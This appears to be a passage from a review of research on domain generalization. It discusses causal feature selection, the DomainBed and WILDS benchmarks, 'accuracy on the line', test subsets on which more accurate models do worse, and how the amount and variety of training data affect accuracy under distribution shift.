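Using only the causal feature gives better predictions once the non-causal relation falls below half its training strength, even if its sign does not flip. But r enters the equation in the same way as x and is non-causal only because it is labeled that way. If s multiplied the x term instead, dropping the cause would help. The simulation therefore shows the value of dropping unstable features, whether or not they are causes. The online course task may be a real example of an unstable cause, since removing a cause improved accuracy at new schools.

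The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for such tables. They note that social scientists rarely expect effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. They show that choosing features by causal knowledge was a bad strategy for these tasks. The reply explains why the strategy could fail but does not give a better one. Checking which features are stable requires labeled data from several environments, and IRM and similar methods were given such data on eight tasks but did not benefit from it.

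Larger shifts might still favor causal models. Nastl and Hardt point to a study in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records would predict low risk for patients with asthma. If hospitals used that prediction to treat them at home, the patients would lose the intensive care that had protected them.

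Census data also provide some evidence for causal guidance. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features from existing ones. When the test data came from another state or a later year, the system kept 91.4 to 95.2 percent of its original performance. A competing system guided by correlations did worse than the unprocessed features in two of the three shifts. These results support using causal knowledge as a guide, but they do not support discarding every feature that is not a cause.

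### DomainBed and WILDS

Research on images had reached a similar result earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared benchmark for methods that train on several environments and predict in a new one. It covers seven datasets, including photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. The paper found that earlier comparisons had used different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Under equal conditions, carefully tuned ERM did at least as well as the specialized methods.

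In 2021 Koh and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of distribution shifts from real applications, such as the shift between tumor slides from different hospitals. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies have found no method that consistently beats ERM on either collection.

The reasons may differ between datasets. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that on Colored MNIST, most methods achieved invariance only across the training environments. On the tumor slides, enforcing invariance made the representation worse for new hospitals.

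### Do these benchmarks test spurious correlation?

On many of these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one. Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Formally, there is a constant a > 0 such that, for every model,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in training environments) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new environment)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Some researchers took the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

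In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that such benchmarks do not test for spurious correlation at all. Suppose color still predicted the label 80 percent of the time in the test environment of Colored MNIST. A model that followed color would then beat one that followed shape, which is right 75 percent of the time, so a method that successfully ignored color would look like a failure. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo's earlier *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) showed that a benchmark is informative if the non-causal correlation reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in the new environment. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend building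 tests around events that break correlations, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) also reports their advice not to average results across datasets, because averages can hide failures.

This criticism explains why ERM does well on DomainBed and WILDS, but it doesn't show that the missing kind of shift is common. If researchers keep only the datasets on which more accurate models do worse elsewhere, they select for cases in which ERM fails. Such datasets are well suited to comparing remedies, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone needs one. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on proponents of causal methods, who would have to supply real datasets on which these methods succeed.

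Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases inside the existing benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the test data for subsets on which models with higher accuracy in training did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy in training and accuracy in testing was 0.86 over the full test set but −0.60 on a subset with 77 percent of the images. In a collection of online comments, almost half the test examples formed a subset with a negative correlation, but in PACS, which includes the sketches, only about 6 percent did.

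An average can hide this pattern. Suppose one model is right on 75 percent of a subset and 80 percent of the other images, while a second model is right on 73 percent of the subset and 90 percent of the others. If the two groups are the same size, the second model has the higher average, 81.5 percent against 77.5 percent, even though it is less accurate on the subset.

A search through so many images could find such subsets by luck, so they checked the correlations on models that were not used in the search. Choosing the images that models most often got wrong gave correlations near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The X-ray subset also had a different share of patients with support devices, which is compatible with a shortcut. But if the new hospital labels borderline cases differently, a model that learned the old convention better would also do worse on those cases,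 without any shortcut.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that ERM is hard to beat on average accuracy, and that higher average accuracy can come with lower accuracy for large groups of cases. Researchers still dispute how often spurious features cause this drop, and whether any training objective reliably prevents it outside datasets built for the purpose.

### More data and more varied data

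Accuracy in new environments does not always rise with accuracy in the old ones, so collecting more data may not be enough. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, tested how the two are related on eight tasks, including flight delays and bank fraud, with 10,000 to about 10 million training rows. Most of the test sets came from a later period than the training data. Accuracy on old and new data mostly improved together up to roughly a million rows, but beyond that the two could diverge.

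The effect of adding training rows depended on the data used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. With validation data from the training period, more rows made neural networks better on old data but worse on new data for several tasks. This effect was weaker for boosted trees. With validation data closer to the test period, performance on new data generally stayed stable or improved. For pretrained models such as TabPFN, which read the training table as part of their input, adding these newer rows to the input improved predictions but did not prevent the decline on new data. The study does not identify the features responsible, so it can't separate spurious correlations from causal relations that changed over time.

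Label noise is one known cause of such a divergence. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that, on Colored MNIST, accuracy inside and outside the training distribution rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The same happened with satellite images, unless training stopped before the network had memorized the noisy labels.

More varied training data can also help because the test environment may no longer be new to the model. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that image collections from the web cover so many styles that they may contain the styles used in the tests. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried pretrained vision-language models on their difficult subsets, the correlations were positive again, between 0.62 and 1.00. They do not count this as robustness,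 because the models may have seen those images in training, or both sets may have been equally unfamiliar to them.

Researchers can measure the variety among environments before training. Zhou and colleagues suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the outcome in every environment, finding the gap between its highest and lowest correlations, and taking the median gap across all features. A median near zero is a sign that the environments may be too alike for an invariance method to work. But the median can miss a few unstable features. If 5 of the 54 features in the voting task reversed their relation to turnout and the other 49 stayed the same, the median gap would be zero.
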